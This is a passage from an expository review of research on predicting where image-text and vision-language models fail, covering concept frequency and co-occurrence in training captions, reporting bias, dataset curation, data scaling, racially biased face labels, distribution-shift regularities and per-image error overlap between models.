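Some of these errors come from the object's name rather than the object itself. "ATM" is ten times as common in LAION as "cash machine", and the user of a zero-shot classifier can choose either. When Parashar and colleagues replaced each class name with its most common synonym, the same network's accuracy on the same flower photographs rose from 68.0% to 76.6%. Average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 62.6% to 66.0%, though accuracy on ImageNet rose by less than a point. They had to leave out synonyms that were too close to another class, such as "big cat" for a tiger when "tabby cat" is also on the list. Anyone predicting errors from counts therefore needs the exact names the user will enter.

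Developers cannot easily remove the imbalance when they collect the data, because limiting the common concepts does not supply pictures that the web lacks. MetaCLIP, a later version of CLIP's recipe, searches web captions for 500,000 phrases and keeps at most 20,000 image-caption pairs for each. According to Parashar and colleagues, the average phrase has about 1,200 pairs, and more than half of the phrases have fewer than 50.

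### Common objects in unusual company

An object may be common in the training data but rare next to the things around it in a particular picture. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, measured this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words share a caption with how often they would do so by chance:

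PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y)) ]

Suppose that among 400 million captions, "muffin" occurs in 400,000 and "rifle" in 200,000 (invented numbers). If the two words occurred independently, about 200 captions would contain both. If only 20 do, the ratio of actual to expected captions is 0.1, and the PMI is about −2.3, using natural logarithms. Pairs that occur together more often than expected by chance have a positive PMI. Because the formula divides by the frequency of each word, a pair does not get a low score just because its words are rare.

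Qu and Xie calculated pointwise mutual information (PMI) for 21,718 words in LAION-400M's captions. They then used an image generator to make 200,000 pictures, each showing an object from an ImageNet class and something else, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could name the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pictures with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. Four models of different sizes all showed this gap, which was only slightly smaller for the largest (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8).

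Image generators also learn from web data and may draw unusual combinations badly, so Qu and Xie repeated the test with real ImageNet photographs. They pasted a picture of another object onto each photograph, at most a tenth of the photograph's size. The gap between unlikely and likely pairs was 10 points. Bad drawing is a less likely explanation here because the main object came from the same real photograph throughout, although the pasted pictures were still generated.

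They report a correlation of 0.97 between PMI and accuracy on the generated pictures. As with single concept frequencies, this must be a correlation between averages. A model is either right or wrong about any one picture, and a factor that changes the chance of being right by 14 points between its extremes can have a correlation of at most about 0.14 with whether the model is right. PMI can therefore identify groups of pictures that a model is more likely to get wrong, but most of the uncertainty about any one picture remains.

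Qu and Xie found a similar pattern in LLaVA-1.5, a VLM that uses a CLIP image encoder. On two question-answering tests, LLaVA-1.5 was 15 points less accurate when the words in the question and the correct answer had a low average PMI. This result is harder to interpret because a language model can sometimes answer without using the picture, by guessing an answer that commonly goes with the words of the question.

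### What people leave out of captions

Counting works only for things that people write down. People tend to leave out of a description whatever seems obvious or unimportant, which is called reporting bias. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) draws on the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued that speakers in a conversation try to give as much information as the listener needs and no more. Someone who posts a photograph of a match writes "at the game today!" without counting the spectators, and someone captioning a picture of a dog and a cat doesn't add "there are no parrots".

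From this they expected captions to contain little about position, number, absence, and what happens before or after the picture is taken. They searched LAION-2B for words that express these things, then read samples to see how often the words described something visible. They also tested VLMs on each kind, using multiple-choice questions for all but counting, where the models gave a number.

| What the question requires | Estimated share of LAION-2B | Five contrastive models trained on LAION | Best of the VLMs with undisclosed data | Guessing |
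|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position ("left of", "under") | 0.1% | 26–31% | 98.5% | 25% |
| Number | 1.7% | 43–64% | 92.3% | 11% |
| Absence ("not red") | 0.1% | 12–13% | 64.7% | 25% |
| Before or after | 0.2% | 52–59% | 97.0% | 50% |

The results match the expected pattern. The contrastive models did clearly better than guessing only on counting, which has the largest share of the captions. But the counting pictures came from LAION itself, so the models may have trained on them. The models did worse than guessing on absence because they tended to ignore the word "not".

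But the log-linear trend does not explain these results. Even 0.1% of two billion captions is about two million, far more than the few thousand examples at which many objects reach good accuracy. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the words combine. Black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour, whereas "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so one example of "before" helps less with the next. If this is right, a forecaster needs to know what kind of concept a word expresses as well as how often it occurs.

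People also captioned the same 100 photographs under different instructions. Two captions in 100 involved absence under ordinary instructions, compared with 52 when the instructions asked for it. People can describe these things but seldom do so unprompted, which is good evidence that the gap in the data comes from how people usually describe photographs.

This is only partly a prediction of failures, because researchers had already reported that models were bad at counting and spatial relations, and three of the four tests adapt benchmarks from 2023. The argument generalises Gal's argument about the traffic lights. It is useful for suggesting new groups to test, since anyone can ask what a person would not bother to mention, even without access to the training data. The weaknesses it identifies may not be permanent, however. The best VLMs in the last column of the table date from 2024 and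 had nearly solved two of the four tasks, though they still struggled with absence.

### Forecasts without the training data

Outsiders studying a closed model have to use another collection as a stand-in for its training data. Udandarao and colleagues found correlations of 0.63 to 0.97 between concept frequencies in the collections they counted, despite large differences in size and filtering. A concept that is rare in one web collection is thus likely to be rare in another. Qu and Xie used PMI from LAION-400M to test a version of LLaVA-1.5 whose image encoder came from OpenAI. It was still useful, though a little less so than for the version whose encoder had trained on LAION-400M. The gaps on the two question-answering tests were 10 and 13 points with the OpenAI encoder, compared with 15 on both with the other.

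Word frequency in books is a more distant stand-in for frequency in the training data. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) looked up how often the names of 11 emotions occur in Google Books. They also tested two VLMs, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL, on video clips of faces, using 45 clips per emotion. They scored each emotion by F1, which is high only if the model finds most clips of that emotion and seldom applies the label to others. English word frequency correlated with these scores at 0.79 for Gemini and 0.80 for Qwen. The models tended to do poorly on emotions with rare names, such as "contempt" and "helplessness".

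With only 11 emotions, a correlation of 0.79 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.37 to 0.94. The correlation may also arise because happiness is easier to see in a face than contempt. Agarwal and colleagues tested two specialist networks that learned from videos without captions. One had an F1 of 0.70 for happiness and 0.18 for contempt, and the other had 0.69 for happiness and 0.04 for helplessness. The rare emotions were also rare in the labelled clips used to train these networks, so the comparison cannot separate rarity from difficulty. The two VLMs' scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so testing one could have predicted which emotions the other recognised poorly about as well as counting words could.

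## What changes when the training data or its size is changed

A model may fail on an object because the object is rare in the training data or because it is hard to recognise, and counting training images cannot show which. An experimenter can find out by retraining the model with different data and everything else unchanged. Retraining on web-scale data is expensive, so many researchers use smaller datasets or compare existing models.

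### Captions, training method or images

CLIP was unusually robust for its time, meaning its accuracy fell relatively little when the test images changed. On ImageNetV2, a later re-creation of the ImageNet test, most models trained on ImageNet lost about 12 percentage points, while CLIP lost about 6. But CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considered five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, the choice of images, the captions, the text prompts used in testing and the contrastive training method.

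Models that do better on ImageNet usually also do better on drawings and unusual photographs. To allow for this, they fitted a curve β to models trained on ImageNet. It gives the accuracy to expect on a changed test from a model's ImageNet score:

effective robustness = accuracy on the changed test − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

If ImageNet-trained models that score 70% on ImageNet typically score 25% on drawings, then a new model that scores 70% on ImageNet and 45% on drawings has an effective robustness of 20 points (these numbers are invented).

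Fang and colleagues isolated the effect of captions by using images that had both captions and category labels. Many ImageNet photographs came from Flickr, so they retrieved the titles, descriptions and tags that users had written for 463,622 of them. One photograph labelled "payphone" was titled "A Phone Call at Night". They trained one ResNet-50 contrastively on the captions and another on the labels. The caption-trained network scored 31.5% on ImageNet and the label-trained one 48.7%, but both lay close to the same curve, so the captions had added no effective robustness. Replacing the captions with phrases like "a photo of a payphone" raised the contrastive network's accuracy to 50.5%, again with no gain in effective robustness.

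The second experiment used YFCC-15M, the Flickr collection, because contrastive image-text models trained on it do show effective robustness. The experimenters first trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that makes the embeddings of two altered versions of the same picture more similar. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, kept the 1.69 million images whose captions named exactly one class, and trained the network to output those names.

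| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet accuracy | Average accuracy on changed tests |
|---|---|---|
| Images with full captions (CLIP's method) | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Images alone, then class names found in captions | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The second method nearly matched the first, although it used text from only 11% of the collection and no language model. It still relied on language for its class names, which came from captions.

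Changing the prompts gave no real gain in over a hundred trials, and neither did applying contrastive methods to ImageNet's own images. To rule out the number of images, Fang and colleagues relied on earlier studies in which training on random subsets lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged. That leaves the choice of images as the main cause. The conclusion is convincing for collections of up to 15 million images, but nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the experiment on CLIP's own data. The study also doesn't show which properties of an image collection make a model robust.

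### Removing pictures that resemble the test

Models trained on web collections may do better on some test images because the collections contain near-copies of them. About 3.1% of the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch have a near-duplicate in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) reports that a LAION-trained model correctly labelled about 35% of the drawings that had no similar picture in the training data, and up to 69% of those that had a duplicate. Someone who can search the training images could therefore use each test image's distance to the nearest one to estimate which test images the model will fail to recognise.

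This correlation does not show that the similar pictures caused the higher accuracy, since drawings with many near-copies may simply be more typical and easier. So the researchers retrained the model without those pictures, as follows:

1. They removed duplicates from LAION-400M, which left about 200 million pairs, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each test drawing, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, measuring similarity by the cosine between CLIP embeddings.
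3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than that, so that the remaining data resembled the test no more closely than ImageNet did.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what was left.

For ImageNet-Sketch, the procedure removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total. Accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell only from 68.7% to 68.3%. A model trained only on ImageNet with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to classify about 14% of the drawings correctly. Removing the closest pictures therefore eliminated about 5 of the 36 points by which the original model exceeded that figure.

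On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, patterns and other renditions of objects, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5% after 5.7 million images were removed. For each of four other tests, the procedure removed fewer than 400,000 images, and accuracy changed by less than half a point. Deleting the half of the 200 million pairs that least resembled the test images did not reduce accuracy on those tests. The content of the training images matters more here than their number, though the discarded half may well have been useful for other tasks.

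Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed only some drawings from the training data. For example, they removed a sketch of a dog if it closely resembled a test sketch, but kept sketches of cats and less similar sketches of dogs. The model may therefore have learned what drawings look like from drawings of other objects and combined this with what it had learned about dogs from photographs. Testing that would require removing every drawing, and nobody has a clear rule for what counts as one (tattoos are a doubtful case).

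### Gal's argument about curation

Gal argued in 2021, before either of these experiments, that robustness depends mainly on how people choose the images and captions. Designers can make a model recognise a dog anywhere in a picture by building this ability into the network, or by supplying many pictures of dogs in different places, all labelled "dog". Gal calls what the model learns in the second way a soft invariance, which holds only over the range that the data covers. If every dog in the training pictures is in the lower half, the model may not recognise one in the upper half.

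A model can learn soft invariances from captions without anyone intending it. People use the word "banana" for both photos and drawings of bananas, so training moves the model's representations of the two closer together and makes it robust to the change. His forecast about traffic lights relies on the same process, so if he is right, the process that makes a model robust also causes some of its blind spots.

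The experiments by Fang and colleagues support the claim that data matters more than the training method, but they give less support to the idea that captions make models robust. With the same ImageNet photographs, training on users' captions, short phrases or category labels led to the same effective robustness. On YFCC-15M, a network learned most of what it needed from images alone. Captions could still matter, because ImageNet contains few drawings, and no wording could have taught the model to match photographs with drawings that were not there. But the results suggest that the choice of images matters more for robustness than the wording of their captions.

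The result of retraining without similar pictures is harder to interpret. If a soft invariance covered only cases very close to the training data, removing the closest drawings should have reduced recognition more than it did. But many drawings remained, so the model could still learn to recognise objects regardless of the medium.

Neither experiment tests the more worrying half of the argument, about what models learn to ignore. In all the tests, models had to identify the main object in a picture, which captions usually name. A direct test would train two models on the same street scenes, one with captions that mention the traffic light and one without, and then compare how well each tells red from green. The closest evidence so far is Kamath and colleagues' finding that models do badly on position and absence, which captions seldom mention.

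### From 10 billion to 100 billion pairs

A developer who cannot tell which images are missing may collect more of everything. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) tested how far this helps in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*. They collected 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, drew random subsets of 1 billion and 10 billion, and trained contrastive image-text models of three sizes on each of the three datasets. Every model processed 100 billion examples in total, so a model with 10 billion pairs saw each pair ten times. Models of the same size therefore used equal computing power and differed only in the number of different pairs they saw.

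The table shows error rates for the largest of the three networks. In the last two rows, the task was to identify where the photograph was taken.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet objects | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 23.5% | 19.8% | 21.4% |
| Bird species | 41.6% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| Household objects from many countries (Dollar Street) | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
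| Everyday objects from many countries (GeoDE) | 6.0% | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| Landmarks | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Location of Dollar Street photographs | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| Country of GeoDE photographs | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |

Increasing the training data from 10 to 100 billion pairs made a significant difference on the culturally diverse tests (p = 0.002) but not on standard tests, which mostly reflect Western content (p = 0.9). Here p is the probability of a difference at least as large if the extra data had no effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that data on this scale matters for inclusive models.

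But most of the gain on the diverse tests was in guessing locations. The error rate fell by an average of 3.6 points on three location tasks, but by only 0.9 points on the three tests that required naming an object or landmark. Recognising that a kitchen is probably in India is a different skill from recognising the stove in it. Among the standard tests, results improved by 2.8 points on bird species and worsened by 1.6 points on CIFAR-100. Whether a test is Western or diverse is therefore a poor guide to which object errors shrink.

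In these results, the frequency trend also did not predict how much a larger collection would help. Across concepts within one collection, accuracy rose by about six points with each tenfold increase in frequency. Making the whole collection ten times larger gave every concept about ten times as many examples but raised ImageNet accuracy by less than one point. Common concepts may be easier to recognise for other reasons, or training repeatedly on the same pictures may help almost as much as adding new ones.

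Some faults did not shrink as the training collection grew. When the models had to choose between "Male" and "Female" for randomly selected ImageNet pictures, they chose "Male" about 85% of the time at every collection size. The gap in accuracy between income groups on Dollar Street also stayed at about 30 points. A VLM built on the middle-sized image encoder averaged about the same with 1 billion pairs (73.6%), 10 billion (72.7%) and 100 billion (73.9%).

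Developers often use CLIP to discard image-text pairs whose text seems not to match the image. When Wang and colleagues used it to select 5 billion English pairs, the resulting model did better on Western tests and worse on culturally diverse ones than a model trained on an unfiltered English sample of the same size. CLIP misjudges some kinds of images, and a model trained without the pairs it wrongly discards can fail on the same kinds.

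### Offensive labels for faces

More data can also make a particular error more common. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, a 2023 audit, compared models trained on LAION-400M and LAION-2B. It reports that the larger collection brought a gain of 1.5% on ImageNet, but that the average score for the label "human being" on photographs of faces halved and the average score for "criminal" on Black faces at least doubled.

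*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to 14 models. Each model was given 597 portraits of people in identical grey T-shirts, with neutral expressions, and eight possible labels: "human being", "animal", three kinds of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". Only three network designs had versions trained on both collections, so the evidence about data size comes from those three. The table shows how often these versions labelled men "criminal".

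| Men's self-reported group | ViT-B/16, 400M → 2B pairs | ViT-B/32, 400M → 2B | ViT-L/14, 400M → 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |

With more data, the error became rarer in the two smaller networks and much more common in the large one, ViT-L/14. ViT-L/14 has nearly three times as many parameters as either of the other two, but it was the only large model compared, so nobody can tell whether its size caused the difference. The pattern was similar for women, except that ViT-B/16 labelled white women "criminal" more often after training on the larger dataset (21%, up from 13%).

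The study's abstract also states that labelling people as apes became rarer with more data. The detailed results give this little support, because the rate was close to zero for every model and could hardly fall further. *DataComp* (2023) likewise reports that its models, trained on images with blurred faces, labelled at most 0.1% of the faces in any group as non-human. This does not show that other errors are rare, since one of those models labelled 20.7% of Black men and 19.3% of East Asian men in a set of photographs as female.

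In the large network, the rise in "criminal" partly replaced another insult, "suspicious person". For Black men, the share labelled "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points, "suspicious person" fell by 65, and the correct label, "human being", gained about one. For white women, "human being" lost 56 points to the two insults. In the smaller networks, "human being" gained in all eight groups. Counting only "criminal" therefore exaggerates some changes and misses others. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels or prompts could reverse the results. They argue that harm which appears with standard settings is still a reason for concern, and they are right, because many users never change those settings.

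The collections differed in filtering as well as size. LAION used CLIP to discard pairs with an image-text similarity below 0.30 from the smaller collection, and lowered the threshold to 0.28 for the larger. The models also differed in how many examples they processed at a time and how many passes they made through the data during training. The comparison therefore shows how results changed from one public model to the next, but not whether the number of images caused the change.

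### Bigger models and misleading surroundings

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) made a much wider comparison, testing 194 public contrastive image-text models on pictures with misleading cues. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the models had to classify people as blond or not, and gender was the misleading cue because few of the blond people are men. In UrbanCars, they had to distinguish city cars from country cars in composite pictures where both the background and a second object, such as a cow, could be misleading. The score was worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the combination of hair and gender, or of car and surroundings, that it handled worst.

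The researchers computed rank correlations, which are 1 if two orderings agree perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training collection | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models were better on average but not on the hardest UrbanCars group. In 26 comparisons that changed only the size of the network, the larger one did better on ImageNet 25 times, but on UrbanCars it did better 12 times and worse 13 times. With a larger network, one version of SigLIP 2 fell from 82.4% to 34.4% accuracy in the worst group, which is below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. The exact correlation depends on the prompts, and averaging over 80 phrasings raised it from 0.05 to 0.19.

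Part of the correlation with data size comes from very small collections, which makes it less encouraging. Models trained on CommonPool, a series of unfiltered web collections of increasing size, had average worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars of 21% with 13 million pairs, 41% with 128 million, 62% with 1 billion and 61% with 12.8 billion. Average ImageNet accuracy still rose in the last step, from 54% to 75%. These averages cover different networks, so they are only indicative, but they fit the finding by Wang and colleagues that some errors stop shrinking once a collection is large.

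Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection with a gain of up to 25 points on UrbanCars, but the models they compared, trained on two collections of about 2 billion pairs, also differed in network design. Models trained on a filtered billion pairs from CommonPool averaged 62.0% in the worst group, the same as those trained on an unfiltered billion, although they were 23 points better on ImageNet. Filtering therefore helps in some cases, but knowing that a dataset is labelled "curated" is not enough to predict that it will.

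For the smaller networks, these results broadly agree with those of Birhane and colleagues. Moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raised the worst-group accuracy of ViT-B/16 on UrbanCars from 66.4% to 67.2% and that of ViT-B/32 from 52.0% to 66.0%, and both networks also labelled fewer men "criminal". The results differ for ViT-L/14. Trained on LAION-2B, it did better than both smaller networks on CelebA and UrbanCars, but it labelled Latino, white and Asian men "criminal" more often than either of them. A developer who chose it for its resistance to misleading backgrounds would not have known from those results that it was worse at labelling these faces.

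### The cost of a clean comparison

Few groups can run the experiments that would settle these questions. Wang and colleagues trained their models on 256 of Google's specialised chips and could not release the data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed several days on eight graphics processors for each model, even with a small network and 200 million pairs. Both report only one accuracy for each training set, so readers cannot tell how much of a difference is due to the random seed. In the LAION retraining, deleting about 0.1% of the data to match an unrelated test changed accuracy on ObjectNet by 1.3 points. This suggests that differences of that size, including several of those between 10 and 100 billion pairs, may be noise.

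The most direct test of the frequency trend would be to remove every picture of one object, retrain the model and check whether it then fails on that object. None of these researchers did this. They also report accuracy for whole tests or groups rather than single images, so their results do not show which images a change in the data affected.

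## What many models get wrong on the same images

To find out whether different models fail on the same images, researchers test many models on one collection and compare their answers image by image. If the failures overlap, an older model's errors give some indication of what the next model will get wrong.

### Accuracy on the line

A model's overall accuracy is often predictable even under distribution shift, when the test images come from a different source than the training data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared the accuracy of more than 3,000 models on images from the training source and from a different one. The models ranged from nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the most similar training picture, to large neural networks. In most comparisons, a model's accuracy on the training source almost determined its accuracy on the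 other, which was usually lower.

The relationship is close to a straight line if both accuracies are first put through the probit function. This converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1:

probit(accuracy on new source) ≈ a + b × probit(accuracy on familiar source)

With the invented values a = −0.4 and b = 1, a model that scores 80% on the familiar source would score 67% on the new one, and a model that scores 95% would score 89%. In the table below, R² is the share of variation in the new scores that the line accounts for.

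| Familiar source → new source | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → a re-creation of its test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet → ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images → later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras → new locations, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras → new locations, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Training models for longer, on more images from the same source, or with different settings moved them along the line but not off it. Pre-training on other data sometimes produced a different line. Fang and colleagues measured effective robustness using a curve, β, that depends on the same regularity.

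The pattern has exceptions. On slides of breast tissue, networks that scored 95% on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95% on slides from a new hospital. On CIFAR-10 pictures with random noise added, R² was only 0.44, but rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same statistical structure as the photographs. Miller and colleagues could not fully explain why some shifts follow a line and others don't. A developer therefore has to test several models on the new source before using the line to predict another model's score.

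### The learning profile of a single image

In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues narrowed the comparison step by step, from all of ImageNetV2 to its dogs and then to one photograph of a dog. A single network is either right or wrong about one photograph. They therefore trained networks repeatedly and calculated how often those at each level of overall accuracy got the photograph right. The resulting curve is the photograph's learning profile:

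profile(p) = probability that a network with overall accuracy p labels this image correctly

Accuracy rose in these experiments because the networks trained for longer. The researchers did 50 training runs on CIFAR-10 and trained each of three network designs ten times on ImageNet. They cite evidence that more data or a larger network has similar effects, but these profiles do not test that.

They sorted images into four types:

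- **Easy:** even networks with low overall accuracy usually get the image right.
- **Hard:** even the most accurate networks usually get it wrong.
- **Compatible:** the chance of a correct answer rises in step with overall accuracy, so networks that are 70% accurate overall get the image right about 70% of the time.
- **Non-monotone:** the chance of a correct answer falls over some range as overall accuracy rises.

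To identify the last type, they added up all the falls in each image's profile and classed the image as non-monotone if the total was above 0.1. For example, if the chance of a correct answer rises to 0.7, drops to 0.4 and then climbs to 0.9, the total is 0.3. They assigned each remaining image to whichever of the other three types its profile most resembled.

One non-monotone photograph shows a Dalmatian with a football. Only the more accurate networks detected the ball, and they then chose labels other than "Dalmatian". As with the ox and the fence, the photograph shows two objects but only one label counts as correct, so a more lenient scoring rule might remove the problem. Wrong or ambiguous labels explain some of the other cases, but not all.

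Average scores hide these falls. The profiles of all the images in the familiar test set average to p by definition, so if one image's profile falls, others must rise faster to compensate. Miller and colleagues plotted the average profile of the images in a second collection, which can rise smoothly even if hundreds of the individual profiles fall.

An image's profile depended little on the network's design. ResNet-18's profiles were much closer to those of DenseNet-121, which has a different design, than to those of a ResNet-18 pre-trained on ImageNet.

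### Why simple theories do not allow reversals

Kaplun and colleagues compared their results with three simplified theories of learning. In the first, every model has a skill s and every image a difficulty d:

chance of a correct answer = Φ(s − d)

Φ, the inverse of the probit function, turns a point on the bell curve back into a percentage. That percentage is a model's chance of recognising an image, and it always rises with the model's skill, s. If s goes from 0 to 1, the chance rises from 31% to 69% on an image of difficulty 0.5, and from 2% to 16% on an image of difficulty 2. Under this formula, no image can become harder as skill increases, and the order of difficulty is the same for every model.

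The same theory accounts for accuracy on the line. Suppose that the difficulties in a collection follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A model's average accuracy is then

Φ((s − μ) / √(1 + σ²))

The probit of a model's accuracy on such a collection of images is a linear function of s. Plotting the probits of models' accuracies on any two such collections against each other therefore also gives a straight line. So the theory can predict average accuracy correctly and still be wrong about the images whose profiles fall.

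The second theory describes an ideal Bayesian learner, which starts with correct probabilities and updates them by the rules of probability. Suppose it gives "ox" a probability of 0.6 and "fence" 0.4, so it answers "ox" and has a 60% chance of being right. The next piece of evidence is equally likely to raise the probability of "ox" to 0.9 or lower it to 0.3. In the first case it answers "ox" and is right 90% of the time, and in the second it answers "fence" and is right 70% of the time. Its expected accuracy therefore rises to 80%. As long as the starting probabilities are correct, extra evidence never lowers expected accuracy, though it may leave it unchanged.

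The third theory divides the space of possible images into small cells and fits a simple function in each. More training data makes the cells smaller, which lowers the maximum possible error everywhere. Error could still rise slightly for a while without exceeding that maximum, so this theory rules out only lasting increases.

Real networks show reversals, so every theory that rules out reversals must make at least one assumption that does not hold for these networks. For example, a single difficulty number per image is not enough. Kaplun and colleagues suggest that the networks may depart from the Bayesian ideal because they start from priors that do not match the world.

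### A thousand images on which better networks did worse

Kaplun and colleagues built a test set of reversals, called CIFAR-10-Neg, to show that reversals are not just rare curiosities. They started from the test images of CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. Wrong labels would also produce reversals, because a better network is more likely to recognise what the picture shows and be marked wrong. To filter out mislabelled images, they fine-tuned CLIP on CIFAR-10 and kept only the images where its prediction matched the label. They then trained several ResNet-18 networks and selected the 100 images in each class with the largest falls in their profiles.

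As the networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, their accuracy on these 1,000 images fell by about 20 points. The researchers had chosen the images because ResNet-18 behaved this way on them, which partly explains its drop. But DenseNet-121, which they hadn't used in the selection, showed the same pattern.

Pre-training removed nearly all of these reversals. In networks pre-trained on ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg rose along with accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10's own test set, pre-training almost eliminated falling profiles, and most images became compatible. This matters as much as the reversals, because web-scale vision models are usually extensively pre-trained before being adapted to a task.

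The results on CIFAR-10-Neg are weaker evidence for the benefit of pre-training than they look. Fine-tuned CLIP scores 100% there by design, because the researchers discarded every image it got wrong. They did not use the networks pre-trained on ImageNet to select the images, but CINIC-10 takes pictures from ImageNet, so those networks may have been trained on some of the images. The result on CIFAR-10's own test set is better evidence because it has neither problem, though it concerns tiny photographs in ten classes.

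It also concerns reversals during the fine-tuning of one network. A web-scale model can still do worse than a smaller relative. In Sarridis and colleagues' comparison, a larger version of SigLIP 2 did far worse than a smaller one on the hardest group of car pictures.

### Negative flips

When a company replaces an old model with a new one, users notice if the new model mislabels a photograph that the old one recognised. Such an image is called a negative flip. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all test images that are negative flips.

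In one of their experiments, they trained the same network design twice on the same ImageNet photographs. The two networks had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, and 6.44% of the images were negative flips. These three figures determine the rest of the table:

| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old network right** | 63.32% | 6.44% (negative flips) |
| **Old network wrong** | 6.39% (positive flips) | 23.85% |

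Average accuracy hardly changed, but about one image in eight went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In the same experiment on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, 7.77% of images went from right to wrong (negative flips).

A much better network still makes some new errors. Yan and colleagues compared AlexNet, an early deep network, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 and found that 3% of ImageNet's test images were negative flips, which AlexNet got right and ResNet-152 got wrong. That is about 1,500 photographs, or 14% of ResNet-152's errors. They also report that two equally accurate ResNet-152 networks differed on 10.4% of the images. They estimate a negative flip rate of 5.2% by assuming that each network was right on half of those images. If the 10.4% includes images that both networks mislabelled in different ways, the true rate is lower.

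Changes to training can prevent many negative flips, which are errors a new network makes on images the old one labelled correctly. Yan and colleagues trained a new network with a penalty for departing from the old network's outputs, and made the penalty heavier on images that the old one had labelled correctly. This cut negative flips on ImageNet from 6.44% to 2.35%, while the error rate barely changed (30.47% instead of 30.29%). Averaging the outputs of many networks, for both the old version and the new, reduced flips to 1.70% and the error rate to about 26%, but required roughly 16 times as many parameters. Since averaging cancels out random differences between training runs, this suggests that most flips between identically trained networks come from chance in training. Researchers were still working on the problem in late 2025, when *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*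 appeared.

The table also shows that the two networks missed many of the same images. Both were wrong on 24% of the images, compared with the 9% or so expected if their errors had been independent. The old network had also missed 79% of the images that the new one got wrong, which is consistent with the lower bound of two thirds that follows from the ResNet-50 copies of D'Amour and colleagues.

### Trivial and impossible images

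Part of this overlap comes from images that nearly every model gets right, which researchers call trivial, and images that nearly every model gets wrong, which they call impossible. In a test of 1,000 images, for example, 600 might be trivial and 100 impossible, leaving 300 as the only ones on which models differ much. If two models each have a two-thirds chance of getting each of those 300 right, independently of one another, each makes about 200 errors and scores 80%. They share about 133 of those errors, or two thirds, but 100 of the shared errors are on the impossible images and the other 33 or so are due to chance.

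Real image collections include some pictures that nearly all tested models label correctly and others that none do. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023) selected the photographs in each ImageNet class that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with the most confidence. The 115 models in their study that were more accurate than ResNet-50 averaged 99.4% accuracy on these photographs. Peychev and colleagues describe an existing collection, ImageNet-Hard, of images that none of the models tested by its creators could label correctly, however the picture was cropped.

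An image that every model gets wrong is not always hard to recognise. Peychev and colleagues cite a review by an expert panel of 676 apparent mistakes on ImageNet by state-of-the-art models. In 298 cases, the model's answer was correct, the picture was ambiguous or the original label was flawed. A forecast that every model will "fail" on such an image may be accurate, but the failure would reflect flaws in the test more than in the models.

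Earlier studies disagree about how far a more accurate model's errors are a subset of a less accurate model's. According to Peychev and colleagues, one study found that they typically are, while another found that different training datasets and objectives can make errors considerably more diverse. AlexNet was right on 14% of the images that ResNet-152 got wrong, which suggests that errors are only approximately nested.

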